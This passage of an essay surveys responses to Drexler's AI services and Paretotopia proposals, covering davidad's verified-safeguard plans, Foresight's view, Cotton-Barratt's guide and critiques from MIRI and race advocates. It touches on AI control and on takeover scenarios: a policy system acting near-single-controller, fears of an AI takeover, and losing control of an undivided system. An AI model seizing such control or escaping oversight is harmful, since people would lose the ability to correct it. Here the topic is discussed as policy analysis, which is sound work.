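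davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, also separates these roles but adds mathematical proof. Some AI services would build a model of the world that human experts could understand. Others would help representatives of different groups express what they wanted in the model's terms. A planning system would then search for policies, and a checking program would prove limits on the harm each could do, assuming the model was accurate. Finally, a "bargaining solver" would calculate how each group would fare and pick a policy that could not be improved for one group without making another worse off. The representatives would decide whether to use it.

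This procedure combines Drexler's services with Pareto improvements. One minimum standard davidad suggests, as an example, is that everyone should keep enough resources to maintain at least their previous standard of living. But the procedure ends with one top-level policy that directs many other systems, perhaps for decades, and builds infrastructure across the planet. Although many parties would choose the policy, it could come close to being a single controller while it ran. Drexler, by contrast, wants several powers to keep their own AI throughout.

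In 2024 davidad replaced the plan with Safeguarded AI, a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme also moved away from specialised systems. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency cancelled a competition to develop AI for the programme because it expected ordinary leading models to soon have many of the necessary abilities. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that the programme moved £18 million to tools for proving that software and other systems are safe.

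The programme had also hoped for international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified safeguards. Ammann now considers timely agreement less likely and has turned to making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. The cybersecurity work is progress on the provably secure software that Drexler expects to come first, but Ammann's change of focus is discouraging for the agreements that are supposed to follow. A separate project, *Gaia Network*, still builds on the original plan and holds that safe AGI will require negotiation between people who want different things.

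### Foresight's version of Paretotopia

The Foresight Institute took up the part of the proposal about abundance, but it is hardly an independent judge, since Drexler founded it with Christine Peterson in 1986. Peterson also co-wrote the book that Duettmann revised for LessWrong readers in *Gaming the Future* (2024). Foresight uses "Paretotropian" to describe a direction of change rather than the end state that Drexler calls "Paretotopian". Its writers want a framework in which people, institutions and AI systems keep making voluntary exchanges that leave each party better off by its own standards, without having to agree on a final goal.

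Foresight Institute also warns that the prospect of an AI taking over the world could provoke a first strike, even if no AI could do it. It therefore wants to make a takeover implausible, and takes the US Constitution as a model. The founders gave officials limited powers and set institutions against one another instead of trying to find perfect rulers. They accepted slower government to avoid tyranny.

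The comparison works better inside a country than between countries, because an American court can order a president to stop, but no court can reliably do this to a nuclear power. Drexler proposes inspections and defences to fill that gap, and Foresight's emphasis on voluntary exchange does not replace them.

One reader of Foresight's book objected to treating every Pareto improvement as a good deal. In an ultimatum game, someone who always accepts one token out of ten may never be offered more. A state that expected to bargain again could refuse a generous settlement for the same reason.

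### Cotton-Barratt's guide and the complaints about clarity

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has followed Drexler's work on AI for more than a decade, published *How and why to read Drexler on AI* in 2026. He values Drexler's refusal to assume that advanced AI will resemble a person. He calls the political part of the work "strategic judo", meaning that Drexler tries to change the situation so that powerful people choose good outcomes for their own reasons.

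In the guide, Cotton-Barratt identifies several gaps in Drexler's work. He finds that Drexler says little about when people would still want agents even if services were very capable, how a world with such enormous capabilities could go badly wrong, or which decisions would determine whether it did. He also wants to know how far economic power will concentrate if only a few companies can afford the largest models. He asks for realistic scenarios of the change in strategy that Drexler recommends, and for concrete steps towards a Paretotopian world.

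A commenter who took part in the 2019 discussion complained that Drexler had ignored such questions even when people asked him. Cotton-Barratt guessed that Drexler left them to others and sometimes found them a distraction from his main message.

Other readers objected to the writing, especially in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which Drexler produced with Claude's help. They called it vague and full of unsupported claims, and one could not work out what problem it was supposed to solve. Cotton-Barratt had found it useful, but concluded that it was a bad place to start and changed his recommendation. He had once hoped that others would translate Drexler's ideas for a wider audience, but now thinks readers have to work the ideas out again for themselves, which makes it hard to tell whether a critic has refuted Drexler or misread him.

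Another commenter questioned why anyone should listen to Drexler. He was one of seven futurists who made 30-year predictions in 1995, and a later evaluation ranked his last. He had expected that by now people would have molecular assemblers, uploaded minds and a way to revive frozen bodies. Defenders replied that in 1986 he had correctly predicted a worldwide hypertext system within a decade, and that he now mostly avoids dates. Cotton-Barratt added that if all these things happened in the next 30 years, the predictions would still be impressive, despite being off by a factor of two. The critic was confident that at most one of them would happen. The record is a good reason to distrust any timetable from Drexler, but it has less bearing on his claims about what is possible.

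### The smaller response to abundance and security

Readers have examined comprehensive AI services far more closely than the rest of the proposal. The services model was the main subject of the 2019 discussion, and later reviews such as *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* still use it to examine whether powerful AI would seek power. Writers have mostly mentioned Paretotopian abundance in passing. Assadi cites it in his work on evolutionary futures, and *Exploring Cooperation*, part of a series of essays on the history of cooperation, includes "paretotropism" in its discussion of whether utopia is possible.

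A forum commenter read Paretotopia as advice not to worry about other people's wealth. Drexler makes a weaker claim in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, where he expects abundance to ease rivalry over status only to some degree.

No strategist or scholar of international relations appears to have published a direct reply to the security essays. Mazarr covers similar ground but mainly sets out his own strategy. Scholars may not have replied because the essays are recent, appeared as an online series rather than in the journals where such scholars debate, and describe defences that nobody can yet build. The people best placed to find mistakes in the security argument have therefore done little to test it, but their silence doesn't show that they think it is wrong.

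### The answers of rival camps

People who want one country to win the AI race would object more to Drexler's timing than to his generosity. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a treaty between equals would be too easy to break, because a small lead could soon become decisive. He suggested that the United States first make sure it will win, then offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs. That offer faces the commitment problem, which is why Drexler wants to settle the terms before either side has won.

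Supporters of a joint international project can accept both AI services and shared abundance. They mainly object that several independent powers might start racing again, while one shared project would have no rival. The original plan by davidad is close to this position. It would require governments to agree on much more than Drexler's proposal does, since they would have to choose a common policy as well as limits on their weapons.

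Those who want a halt reject the services half of the proposal on technical grounds. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which calls for a halt, argues in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) that dividing AI into services would either leave the services too weak to matter or put so much general intelligence into one of them that the whole alignment problem would come back. He also expects somebody to build an undivided system, and lose control of it, before people with limited services could make the world safe.

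*MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* points out that a shutdown is the right response if aligning a powerful system is very hard, but that research should come first if it is easier. It adds that experienced people disagree widely about how hard it is. A shutdown would need much the same inspections that Drexler proposes.
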